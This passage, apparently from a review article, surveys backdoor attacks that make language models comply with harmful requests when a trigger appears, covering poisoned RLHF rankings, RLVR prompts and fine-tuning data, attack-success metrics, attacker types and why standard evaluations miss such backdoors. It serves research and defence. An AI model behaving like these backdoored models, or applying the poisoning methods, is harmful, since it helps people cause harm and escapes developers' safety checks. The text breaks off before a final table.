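# Refusal Removal as the Target Behavior of Backdoor Attacks on Language Models

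## What a backdoor is and what it means to remove refusals

A backdoor is a behavior that someone has trained into a language model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a topic or a style of sentence. Without the trigger, the model answers more or less as usual. Researchers call what the model does when the trigger is present the target behavior, and they have planted many kinds, from insults to insecure code. When the target behavior is refusal removal, the trigger makes a chat model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Benchmarks usually list this behavior as "jailbreaking".

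Judging how serious a refusal-removing backdoor is requires answering three questions. How does refusal removal differ from other target behaviors, such as slanting what a model writes about a subject or making it refuse harmless requests? What can we conclude from tables that rank attacks on refusal removal? And is a secret trigger any worse than the ordinary tricks of phrasing that already get harmful answers out of untampered models? The answers depend on how a model comes to refuse.

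### How a chat model learns to refuse

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a very large amount of internet text. Most of its refusals come from later, much smaller rounds of training. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the classic sequence in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning as supervised fine-tuning, reward modeling, and then reinforcement learning.

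In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Training lowers the loss, which is high when the model gives the example answer a low probability. To teach refusal, developers mix harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, into a larger set of ordinary requests with helpful answers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier experiments, reports that making refusals about 5% of the examples is often enough for the model to respond safely to about 95% of harmful prompts.

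Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works less directly. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) divides it into four stages, starting with supervised fine-tuning. In the second stage, the model produces two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one, for instance the less harmful. The third stage uses these choices to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers to prompts, so that preferred answers score higher than rejected ones. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the chat model until its answers score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

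In the ranking stage, people compare answers instead of writing refusals, and the reward model extends their preferences, imperfectly, to answers nobody compared. When Rando and Tramèr trained a reward model on untampered data, it matched the human choice on 73% of held-out pairs, which they describe as on par with the best results for that dataset. A dishonest ranking could plausibly pass for an honest difference of judgment in data that noisy.

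Developers now have other methods as well. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared plain supervised fine-tuning with two of them: fine-tuning on written reasoning that justifies each safety decision, and preference optimization, which learns from ranked pairs without a separate reward model. In three open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the choice of method changed how the models computed a refusal internally. No method achieved all three of the study's goals: refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and safety behavior that small edits can correct. Refusal is a trained tendency, and further training can weaken it or make it conditional.

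### Poisoning, prompting and retraining

In data poisoning, an attacker controls part of a model's training data, and the poisoning rate is the share of training examples they control. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the model itself or the procedure that trains it. This difference matters because a data poisoner can only supply examples and hope that someone else's training produces the backdoor, whereas a model poisoner can keep adjusting until the backdoor works. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) covers 65 papers and finds that some researchers use "poisoning" only for tampering with data, while others include tampering with the training procedure. "Stealthiness" likewise means difficulty of detection in some papers and a low poisoning rate in others.

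*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a harmless example of how a backdoor forms. A small model learns to answer trivia questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. But in a fraction of the training examples, a short phrase precedes the question and the answer agrees with the user's mistake. The trained model corrects users unless the phrase appears, in which case it agrees with them. An outsider would have to guess the phrase to discover this by testing.

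Refusal removal has the same structure, with compliance in place of agreement. These backdoors can also be universal, meaning that the trigger works on any harmful request, including requests on topics absent from the poisoned data. Rando and Tramèr coined the term "universal jailbreak backdoor" for this case.

A backdoor is easy to confuse with a prompt jailbreak, because the two can look identical in use: someone types a prompt and the model complies with a request it should have refused. A prompt jailbreak works on an unpoisoned model, for example by wrapping the request in instructions that conflict with the safety training. It exploits a weakness that training happened to leave, whereas someone who plants a backdoor creates the weakness. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) points out that planting a backdoor requires at least partial access to the model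 or its training, while using one requires only the ability to send a prompt.

The other related attack is fine-tuning that removes refusals for every user, which NIST calls fine-tuning circumvention. It can require little data, as the title of *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) indicates. But the resulting model complies with whoever asks, so a tester with a list of harmful requests will notice at once. A well-made backdoor can pass that test. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) write in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that standard evaluations can miss backdoors because the bad behavior appears only under very specific conditions, which the evaluations do not recreate.

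### The training objective

A backdoored model therefore has two lessons to learn at once. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks, write the combined objective for supervised fine-tuning as

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}\big(f_\theta(x_c), y_c\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BD}}\big(f_\theta(x_b), y_b\big)\right]$$

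Here $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, and training searches for the parameters that minimize the average of the bracketed sum. The pair $(x_c, y_c)$ is a clean prompt with its proper answer, and $(x_b, y_b)$ is a prompt containing the trigger, with the answer the attacker wants. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the second loss counts relative to the first.

The clean term rewards the model for behaving normally when the trigger is absent. The backdoor term rewards it for the target behavior when the trigger is present, which for refusal removal means complying with a harmful request.

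When the target is refusal removal, clean data with only harmless questions would let the model make both losses small by complying with every request. The model would then have lost its refusals altogether instead of gaining a backdoor. Including harmful requests without the trigger, answered by refusals, prevents this. Souly and colleagues included such examples when they planted refusal removal by fine-tuning, and their models continued to refuse harmful requests that lacked the trigger.

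The formula fits some attacks better than others. An attacker who trains the model can choose $\lambda$, but for one who only slips examples into another party's data, the number of poisoned examples has roughly the same effect. In RLHF, a dishonest annotator can only rank answers, not write $y_b$, so the trigger must first distort the reward model's scores, which are then used to train the chat model.

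### How researchers measure it

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test prompts that produce the target behavior. For refusal removal, this is the share of harmful requests that the model complies with. Careful studies report the ASR both with and without the trigger in the prompts. The trigger effect is the ASR with the trigger minus the ASR without it, in percentage points. For refusal removal, the ASR without the trigger is also the false-trigger rate, which is how often the backdoored model complies with harmful requests that lack the trigger.

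Take an invented model and 100 harmful requests. Without the trigger the model answers 10 of them and refuses 90. With the trigger added to the same requests it answers 85. The measures come out as follows:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| ASR with the trigger | 85% |
| ASR without the trigger | 10% |
| Trigger effect | 75 percentage points |
| False-trigger rate | 10% |

Suppose a second model also answers 85 requests with the trigger but answers 80 without it. Here the trigger adds only 5 points, so an attacker hardly needs it, yet the two attacks would look equal in a table that listed only the triggered ASR.

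Some of the compliance counted in the "false-trigger rate" may predate the poisoning, so the name can mislead by suggesting that the backdoor is activating by accident. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests a backdoor attack on LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, two models that write by filling in masked words instead of proceeding from left to right. On harmful prompts, the backdoored LLaDA complied 89% of the time with the trigger and 18% without it, while the backdoored Dream complied 87% and 3% of the time. LLaDA has the higher ASR, but Dream has the larger trigger effect, 84 points against 71. The paper attributes LLaDA's 18% to the model's own readiness to comply, not to the backdoor. Separating the two requires a third measurement, the same model's compliance rate before poisoning. In the invented example, if the unpoisoned model had already answered 8 of the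 100 requests, the poisoning would account for a rise of only 2 points in untriggered compliance.

Many papers also report clean accuracy, but the term has more than one meaning. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* uses it for the share of untriggered questions that the model answers correctly, which is about 0.88, against an ASR near 1.00 for a working backdoor. Souly and colleagues use it for the share of untriggered prompts on which the target behavior does not appear. When those prompts are harmful requests, this is 100% minus the false-trigger rate and does not measure how well the model still does ordinary tasks. They add a stricter check, near-trigger accuracy, which tests whether the model also ignores strings that resemble the trigger.

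Papers also differ in how they judge a model's answers. Souly and colleagues had GPT-4o sort answers into compliance and refusal, and the diffusion-model study used a DeepSeek model as its judge. Rando and Tramèr scored the harmfulness of their final chat models' answers with an unpoisoned reward model, which gives an average score rather than a success rate. A difference of a few points between two papers may therefore be due more to the judges than to the attacks.

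### Who plants the backdoor

The literature assumes three kinds of attacker, who differ mainly in how much of the training they control.

One kind of attacker contributes training data. In Rando and Tramèr's work, this is an annotator who writes prompts and ranks answers for an RLHF project. Souly and colleagues consider attackers who alter public web text that developers collect for pretraining, and attackers who infiltrate the contractors that supply fine-tuning data. They regard the web route as practical and note that the contractor route is less well studied. At least one case has been reported outside the laboratory. According to *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on hidden tampering with AI systems, a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" placed text in public code repositories that were used to train DeepSeek R1, and users could then bypass the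 model's safeguards. NIST, by contrast, considers poisoning attacks in general difficult to mount in the real world, and its documented examples (a Twitter chatbot, a spam filter and a malware-scanning service) involve no hidden trigger.

Another attacker, described by Li and colleagues, trains a backdoored model privately and uploads it to Hugging Face, a public repository, where developers adopt it without knowing about the backdoor. This attacker controls every term of the training objective and can test the model before releasing it. The attack could reach many people, since Fendley and colleagues counted over 250 million downloads of the site's four most popular models.

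The third is an insider at a developer. Banerjee and Aarne list insiders among the main threats, alongside nation-states, terrorist organizations and misaligned AI agents, and Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) also names company employees. Both are mainly concerned with secret loyalties, meaning models that covertly serve an attacker's interests. Banerjee and Aarne class backdoors with trigger phrases as the more basic threat, which is already technically feasible. The insider threat applies to refusal removal mostly by extension, because an employee with access to the training data and code could do whatever an annotator or a publisher of models can, and could do it to a model that the public has good reason to trust.

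## How refusal removal differs from sentiment steering and forced refusal

The BackdoorLLM benchmark (Li et al.) plants several target behaviors in the same models. It defines sentiment steering as an attack in which the trigger changes the sentiment a model expresses towards a topic in open-ended discussion. In forced refusal, which it calls "targeted refusal", the trigger makes the model give a specific refusal instead of an answer, which makes the model less useful. It calls refusal removal, as described above, "jailbreaking".

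Forced refusal and refusal removal act on different requests, so they are not exact opposites. The table below shows the behavior an attacker aims for, with changes from an unpoisoned model in bold.

| Request | Unpoisoned model | Sentiment steering | Forced refusal | Refusal removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no trigger | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Ordinary, with trigger | Helps | **Helps, with a slant** | **Refuses** | Helps |
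| Harmful, no trigger | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Harmful, with trigger | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | **Complies** |

Adding the right trigger to ordinary questions will reveal a forced refusal at once, and probably heavy-handed sentiment steering too. The same test does not reveal refusal removal, because the model would answer ordinary questions even without the trigger. BackdoorLLM therefore tests steering and forced refusal on ordinary instructions and refusal removal on harmful ones, so its success rates for different targets come from different prompts.

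### Who supplies the trigger and who is harmed

The best-known steering attack is virtual prompt injection, which Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*. The attacker picks a trigger scenario, such as any discussion of Joe Biden, and an instruction that the model should silently follow in that scenario, such as to describe Biden negatively. The backdoored model $M$ should then behave as follows:

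$$M(x)=\begin{cases}\text{response to } x\oplus p & \text{if } x\in\mathcal{X}_t\\ \text{response to } x & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is what the user typed, $\mathcal{X}_t$ is the set of requests that fit the scenario, $p$ is the attacker's instruction (the "virtual prompt"), and $\oplus$ joins the two texts. A user who asks for an analysis of Biden's health care plan gets the answer they would have got if they had also asked for the analysis to be hostile. The virtual prompt never appears in the input, so inspecting the conversation would not expose it. In the main experiment, on the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca, the share of negative responses rose from 0% to 44.5% for Biden, from 6% to 72% for OpenAI, and from 10% to 32% for abortion.

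The victim of this attack is the user, who unknowingly supplies the trigger by raising a topic and is then misled. The attacker may even be the company or person who built the model. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, assume a builder who wants to shift public opinion and targets the model's own users.

In refusal removal, the person typing the trigger is usually the attacker, or someone the attacker has told about it, and wants the harmful answer. Rando and Tramèr compare their trigger to "sudo", the command that lets a user act with an administrator's powers. The harm falls on anyone the answer helps that person hurt. A steering backdoor can affect everyone who raises the trigger topic without further action by the attacker, but a refusal-removing backdoor does little until someone who knows the trigger gets access to the model.

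Forced refusal also hurts the user by denying them help, but a third party may supply the trigger. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes such a case, except that the model produces gibberish instead of a refusal. A publisher could put the trigger on its web pages so that a model that retrieves them cannot produce anything useful from the text. An older attack, described in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (Shu and colleagues, 2023), made models refuse too often, but Yan and colleagues describe its method as acting on all inputs. An attack that needs no trigger is poisoning but not a backdoor in the sense used here.

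Two newer attacks do not fit this scheme neatly. In *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026), the trigger is a word in the model's own earlier answer, so the user does not have to type it, though someone still has to ask the harmful question. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) includes a backdoor that makes the model give dangerous advice when the prompt mentions a particular country. In the paper's example, the user is a parent whose child has swallowed a cleaning product. The user is innocent and the output is harmful, but the backdoor does not remove a refusal, because an unpoisoned model would also have answered, with better advice.

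Attack names can obscure these differences. In the original virtual prompt injection (VPI) attack, an ordinary topic sets off the backdoor. BackdoorLLM includes an attack labelled "VPI", but its trigger is a fixed phrase at the start of the instruction, which few innocent users would type by chance. The benchmark also uses this attack for both refusal removal and steering. Its "VPI" scores are therefore weak evidence about the original threat.

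### What counts as success

A forced refusal is easy to recognize because it hardly varies. In Li and colleagues' examples, the backdoored model gives nearly the same sentence whether the user wants a joke, an edited sentence or the name of a famous computer scientist, so a program can search for that sentence. Li and colleagues think this consistency is one reason defences work better against forced refusal than against refusal removal.

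Steering is harder to score because a response can be slanted without containing any telltale phrase. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT label the sentiment of each response as positive, neutral or negative. When they used the same attack method to plant a fixed line of code in Python answers, they searched for that line instead. BackdoorLLM's steering is cruder than its definition suggests, because nearly all the printed examples open with the same insult to the user, whatever the topic. This is closer to a fixed output than to a change of tone.

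Refusal removal has no single target sentence to check for, because each harmful request needs its own answer, often a long one. The obvious shortcut, counting any response without a refusal phrase as a success, can produce both false positives and false negatives.

*SafetyEdit* (2026), which plants refusal removal by editing a model's parameters, gives an example from a competing method. When asked for a fraudulent letter from a tax agency, without the trigger in the prompt, the competitor's model gave a disclaimer about fictional use and then wrote the letter. A search for cautious language could have counted this answer as a refusal, but a safety classifier labeled it unsafe, and StrongREJECT, which grades answers from 0 to 100, gave it 75. We cannot infer from this one example how often such answers occur.

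The opposite error appears in the work of Zhang and colleagues. One of their poisoned models responded to a triggered harmful request with rambling, incoherent text, which was not a refusal but was unusable as an answer.

Researchers therefore need to judge the content of the answers. Mahmoud and colleagues count a forced refusal when the model explicitly refuses, but they use Llama Guard 3, a model trained to classify unsafe text, to decide whether refusal removal has worked. An attack success rate (ASR) of 90% means that the model refused nine requests in ten for forced refusal, but that the classifier judged nine answers in ten unsafe for refusal removal. The second rate doesn't measure how accurate or useful those answers were.

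### What an unpoisoned model already does

Untampered models rarely refuse to tell a joke, so the backdoor causes almost every forced refusal in a test. The four unpoisoned models in BackdoorLLM's main comparison showed the target refusal on at most 0.3% of untriggered prompts and the target sentiment on about 0.1%. The same models already complied with between 11% and 84% of harmful requests. If a model already answers 84% of harmful requests, a trigger can raise that rate by at most 16 percentage points.

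The near-zero baseline for steering is partly due to the benchmark's use of a stock insult, which no normal model would produce. With real opinions, the baseline depends on the direction of the slant. Yan and colleagues found that clean Alpaca was already positive in 82.5% of its responses about Biden. Positive steering raised this to 93%, a gain of only 10.5 points, while negative steering produced a gain of 44.5 points. Without the baseline, a reader would think the positive attack was stronger because of its 93% ASR.

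Das and colleagues found the same asymmetry in more than 1,000 evaluations of backdoors that slant answers about Biden, abortion and OpenAI. They had a language model grade the answers' negativity and rescaled the grades to run from 0 to 1. Unpoisoned Llama-2-7B averaged 0.13. The strongest positive backdoor lowered this only to 0.10, while the strongest negative one raised it to 0.61. Triggers based on a topic generally produced stronger negative slants than those based on particular words.

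Topic triggers also make the trigger effect hard to measure, because a tester cannot remove Biden from a question about his health care plan and still ask the same question. Yan and colleagues instead compared poisoned and clean models on the same questions, and separately checked that the slant did not appear on other topics. Most work on refusal removal uses a trigger word, so a tester can run the same request with and without it.

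BackdoorLLM has two more targets that fall between steering and refusal removal. In toxicity attacks, the trigger makes the model produce abusive statements, and in bias attacks, prejudiced ones. Both override safeguards, as refusal removal does, but they give the output a particular character instead of making the model answer whatever harmful request the user makes. High baselines can be a problem here too, as in the benchmark's bias tests, where the Llama models already counted as biased in about 90% of cases or more without a trigger. Commercial slant doesn't require a trigger. Zhang and colleagues trained models to prefer one product over another for every user who asked for a comparison.

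### Narrow targets and universal triggers

Before anyone planted a universal jailbreak backdoor, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) showed that one trigger could affect many tasks. The models were trained to follow written instructions for tasks such as classification and summarizing, and the main trigger was the name "James Bond".

One of their attacks made the models treat any text containing the name as positive. They tested it on 13 classification tasks not used in training, including detecting insults and hate speech. When the name was inserted into negative examples, models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters gave the wrong label nearly 100% of the time. Another attack was meant to spoil the output on any task. The poisoned model's answers averaged two characters, while the correct answers averaged 28.

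The attack affected tasks that were absent from the poisoned data, but it only made the model produce a positive label or a broken answer. Rando and Tramèr cite it as the closest earlier work and call their own backdoor universal by contrast, because the model has to give a fitting answer to any harmful request that contains the trigger.

They also argued that this generality came from RLHF, and that backdoors planted by supervised fine-tuning stay tied to particular prompts or concepts. Later results weaken the second claim. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) planted refusal removal by fine-tuning, and the behavior carried over to harmful questions that differed in meaning from the poisoned ones.

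Still, many experiments do not test whether a backdoor removes refusal for all harmful requests. BackdoorLLM, for example, takes its test requests from the same collection as its poisoned examples. Success on these requests shows that the model did not just memorize individual ones. To establish that the backdoor works on all harmful requests, a study would need to leave whole topics out of the poisoned data and test on those topics.

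### Does the backdoor release an ability or teach one?

There is good evidence that refusal removal releases something the model can already do. This could explain how it differs from sentiment steering and forced refusal if those targets teach the model a new output, but that is much less certain.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) studied the lists of numbers that represent a chat model's internal state as it reads a prompt. The researchers found a direction, meaning a consistent pattern of change in those numbers, that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. When they erased this direction, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions began to produce unsafe answers. Erasing it adds no harmful knowledge, so the models must already have been able to answer.

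Backdoors can exploit the same structure. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) builds a shift towards compliance into the model's weights, so that it takes effect when the trigger is present. In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, replacing one word of the earlier conversation with the trigger weakened the internal refusal signal, even though the harmful question stayed the same.

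The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in *The 'Sure' Trap* that removed every harmful prompt from the fine-tuning data. The model learned only to begin its answers to harmless requests with a word of agreement when the trigger was present, but it then did the same for harmful requests. The paper concludes that the trigger brought back unsafe behavior. The reported rate of 100% counts the word of agreement, so it does not measure how often a harmful answer followed. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025), which compares five kinds of backdoor, explains another attack of this type similarly: the model learns to agree when the trigger is present, and this behavior extends to requests it should refuse.

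But a chat model can already refuse, too. In the single-direction study, adding the refusal direction instead of erasing it made models refuse harmless instructions. A forced-refusal backdoor can therefore use an existing ability, as refusal removal does, even if the exact wording is new. The two attacks also overlap inside Qwen3-8B, where Mahmoud and colleagues found that suppressing one internal feature reduced the success of refusal removal on triggered prompts by 89% and that of forced refusal by 100%. Suppressing the feature made no difference to a backdoor that misclassified sentiment, so the overlap does not extend to every target.

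Any chat model can criticize a politician, but Yan and colleagues got more negativity from their sentiment-steering backdoor than from asking for it. Clean Alpaca, when explicitly instructed to be negative, was negative about Biden in 11% of responses, against 44.5% for the backdoored version. The stronger model that wrote the poisoned answers reached 44% when given the instruction. Training on those answers seems to have given Alpaca some of the stronger model's skill at following the instruction. Alpaca was a small, early model, and the gap between the backdoor and the instruction might be narrower in a model that follows instructions well.

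The idea of release also assumes that the model has already learned to refuse. Zhang and colleagues poisoned the first stage of training, before their models had learned to refuse, and refusal removal was the only one of their four targets that did not survive later safety training. Refusal may also involve more than one mechanism. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found distinct directions for them, and several components of refusal remained after researchers removed one. A trigger could plausibly release some kinds of harmful answers more readily than others, which is another reason to test universality topic by topic.

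The three attacks also differ in how much of the output the attacker has to specify. Forced refusal requires the attacker to specify a sentence, and sentiment steering requires an attitude. Refusal removal can require little more than getting the model to comply, because the model supplies the content of the answer. The potential harm therefore depends heavily on the model's knowledge. The same poisoned data could do more damage in a more capable model, even if the attacker knows no more about the subject of the harmful requests.

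## Experiments that plant the backdoor at different stages of training

Researchers have tried to plant backdoors that remove refusals at every main stage of a chat model's training, and also by editing a finished model. An attacker can supply web documents in pretraining, example answers in supervised fine-tuning, and rankings or prompts in reinforcement learning. A backdoor planted at an earlier stage has to survive more subsequent training.

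### Poisoning the human rankings

The attacker in Rando and Tramèr's experiment is one of the annotators who rank answers for RLHF. The attacker writes a harmful request, adds the trigger at the end, and marks the more harmful of the model's two answers as the better one. Collecting new human rankings would have cost too much, so Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack on a public dataset of about 42,500 conversations that Anthropic's annotators had ranked for harmlessness. They added the trigger to a chosen share of the conversations and swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those conversations.

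The swap takes effect through the loss used to train the reward model:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(r_\phi(p,x^{-})-r_\phi(p,x^{+})\big)}$$

Here $r_\phi(p,x)$ is the reward model's score for answer $x$ to prompt $p$, $x^{+}$ is the preferred answer and $x^{-}$ is the rejected one. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's. In a poisoned example the harmful answer is in the preferred position, so training raises its score. In the untouched examples training raises the safe answer's score instead, and the trigger distinguishes the two groups. If the attack works, the reward model scores safe answers higher on ordinary prompts and harmful answers higher on prompts with the trigger.

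Rando and Tramèr measured the reversal on about 2,200 test conversations, with and without the trigger. They counted how often the answer that the original annotator preferred got the higher score.

| Poisoning rate | 7B, no trigger | 7B, with trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
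| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

With 0.5% poisoning (212 conversations), the 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the safer answer higher in 42.5% of triggered pairs, down from 73.3%. This is closer to the 50% expected from random guessing than to the roughly 27% expected from a complete reversal, which the models approached only at poisoning rates of around 5%. Accuracy without the trigger hardly changed, so a developer who tested the reward model on ordinary data would have no reason to suspect a backdoor. Six other triggers, including a single character, gave similar results.

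### From the reward model to the chat model

Rando and Tramèr found it much harder to get the backdoor into the chat model, which learns from the reward model's scores in the last stage of RLHF. The backdoor appeared in chat models of both sizes at a poisoning rate of 5%, or about 2,100 conversations. It did not appear at 4%, even though the 7B reward model's triggered accuracy had fallen to 30.4% at that rate.

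One reason is that the annotator cannot write harmful answers for the chat model to imitate, so the chat model has to produce a harmful answer to a triggered prompt itself before the reward model can reward it. More poisoned prompts give the chat model more chances to do this and widen the gap between the reward model's scores for harmful and safe answers. Another reason, Rando and Tramèr suggest, is that honest annotators often disagree, so a method that tolerates their disagreements may also tolerate some dishonest rankings.

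Either of two changes lowered the threshold to 3%. The first was to poison only conversations about murder. The trigger then worked well on that topic but had little effect on others, so the attack was no longer universal. The second was to run the reinforcement learning over the data twice. This backdoor was weaker than the one from a single pass at 5%, even though two passes at 3% expose the chat model to more poisoned prompts in total. Rando and Tramèr took this as a sign that the share of poisoned data matters more than the total number of poisoned prompts. Experiments with other training methods, described below, suggest the opposite.

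They concede that 5% may be impractical for a real attacker. Their setup also gives the attacker some help, because the same person writes the prompt and ranks the answers, nobody checks the rankings, and the developer reuses the same prompts for reinforcement learning.

Rando and Tramèr reported average harmfulness scores on 224 prompts, not an attack success rate. Chen, Zhang and Pei (2025) later measured that rate for the 10%-poisoned 7B chat model that Rando and Tramèr had released, in *Injecting Universal Jailbreak Backdoors into LLMs in Minutes*. On three sets of harmful prompts, the model complied about 89% of the time with the trigger and between 17% and 31% of the time without it. However, fewer than 1% of its answers were longer than one sentence. The classifier that Chen and colleagues used checks whether an answer follows the instruction, and a single sentence can do that without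 giving much help.

Rando and Tramèr call their training process brittle and note that some models wrote poorly formatted or useless text. In the samples they print, the models with 10% poisoning sometimes answer a request with a word or two of agreement when the trigger is present, and with only an ellipsis when it is absent. The experiment is good evidence that dishonest rankings can remove refusals, but weak evidence that the resulting answers would help anyone do harm.

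### Poisoning a reward that a program computes

Developers now use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train many models to reason. A program checks the answer to a mathematics problem, or runs tests on a piece of code, and the result becomes the reward. RLVR therefore needs neither the human rankings nor the reward model that Rando and Tramèr targeted. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker can still plant a backdoor that removes refusals by adding prompts to the training set, without changing the checking program.

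The attack depends on an asymmetry in the rewards. On a poisoned prompt, the model can earn the reward if it goes along with a harmful request, but not if it refuses. The training algorithm samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(\mathbf{r})}{\text{std}(\mathbf{r})}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$ and $\mathbf{r}$ is the list of rewards for all the answers to that prompt. Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose that two of eight answers comply and earn a reward of 1, while six refuse and earn 0. The compliant answers then get a value of about 1.7 and the refusals about −0.6, so the rare behavior gets a strong push. If all eight refuse, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The attack therefore needs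 a model that already complies occasionally. Guo and colleagues found that safety-trained models do so if one samples enough answers, which fits the view that refusal removal releases an existing ability.

They added 200 poisoned prompts to training sets of roughly 8,000 to 13,000 problems, a poisoning rate of about 2%. The table gives the ASR with the trigger for each model and training subject. The "unpoisoned" column gives the original model's rate.

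| Model | Unpoisoned | Mathematics | Science | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.1% | 74.4% | 71.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9% | 67.1% | 61.9% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.1% | 64.3% | 60.5% | 62.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 24.6% | 73.2% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.0% | 75.7% | 72.9% | 76.3% |

The average triggered rate is 69%, about 55 percentage points above the unpoisoned average. Guo and colleagues' headline figure is a 73% average degradation in safety, which is higher than this table supports. They also attacked a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. Its ASR was 84.2% after training on mathematics. Longer reasoning did not protect it, as the rate was 83% when the reasoning was short and 87% when it was longest.

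These rates are hard to compare with those from other experiments because Guo and colleagues sampled eight answers to each request and counted a success if any was harmful. By that rule, a model that complied on 20% of independent attempts would score 83%. For Qwen2.5-7B, they also reported that the average harmfulness score with the trigger rose from 0.05 before poisoning to 0.35 after. This is a large increase, but it looks less dramatic than the rise from 14% to 67%.

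The trigger, a long set of instructions rather than a secret word, also raises compliance without any poisoning. On three benchmarks, the unpoisoned Qwen2.5-7B complied with an average of 14% of plain harmful requests and 23% of requests with the trigger. The poisoned model complied with 65% of the triggered requests, so the poisoning accounts for about 42 points of the rise from 14%, and the wording of the trigger for about 9. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the trigger's length makes it easier to detect.

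The results also do not include a false-trigger rate, which would show how often the poisoned models complied with harmful requests when the trigger was absent. Guo and colleagues report a "clean accuracy" that combines refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones, so it does not show this rate separately. Even the unpoisoned models scored below 40% on it. Poisoned models scored about the same as models that had gone through the same training without poison, which suggests that the poison did little extra damage to untriggered behavior.

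### Whether supervised fine-tuning generalizes

Rando and Tramèr claimed that reinforcement learning made the backdoor universal. To test this, they trained 7B models on the same poisoned data using only supervised fine-tuning, at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, where the full RLHF attack had succeeded. The trigger did not produce harmful answers to unseen prompts and topics, and they took this as confirmation of their claim.

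Souly and colleagues later got a different result. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on triggered harmful questions with harmful answers, an equal number of untriggered harmful questions with refusals, and ordinary instructions. They tested it on held-out questions, and used another language model to remove training questions that resembled the test questions. One model they examined closely, trained on 100 poisoned examples among 1,000, complied with 96% of the triggered requests and none of the untriggered ones. It ignored strings that resembled the trigger 93% of the time. This agrees with the result from *The 'Sure' Trap* described above.

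The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflict. Rando and Tramèr started from Llama-2 models that had only been pretrained, whereas Souly and colleagues started from a chat model that already refused every question in their dataset. If a trigger removes refusals by releasing an ability that safety training has suppressed, it has less to release in a model that has barely learned to refuse. Rando and Tramèr's baselines fit this explanation. Reinforcement learning made their unpoisoned models much more harmless than supervised fine-tuning alone did, so the fine-tuned models probably had only a weak tendency to refuse.

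The poisoned answers also differed. Rando and Tramèr used whichever of two existing answers the original annotator had rejected, and in many pairs that answer may have been only slightly worse than the other. Souly and colleagues had a language model check that every poisoned answer complied with the request. A model would learn to comply much less strongly by imitating Rando and Tramèr's answers than by imitating Souly and colleagues' answers.

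A third difference is how the studies measured the backdoor's effect. Rando and Tramèr looked at harmfulness scores from a reward model, while Souly and colleagues counted compliant answers. A backdoor that worked on a minority of prompts would be easier to miss in a distribution of scores than in a count of compliant answers.

A lack of untriggered refusals cannot explain Rando and Tramèr's negative result, because most of their data consisted of untriggered conversations with the safer answer preferred. In other experiments, though, such examples make the difference between a backdoor and a general loss of safety. Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolf Hidden in Sheep's Conversations*, fine-tuned chat models with five attacks taken from the BackdoorLLM benchmark. They first mixed the poisoned examples with ordinary harmless ones, then repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful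 requests making up 10% of the data. The results for Llama-3-8B, as judged by GPT-4o, were:

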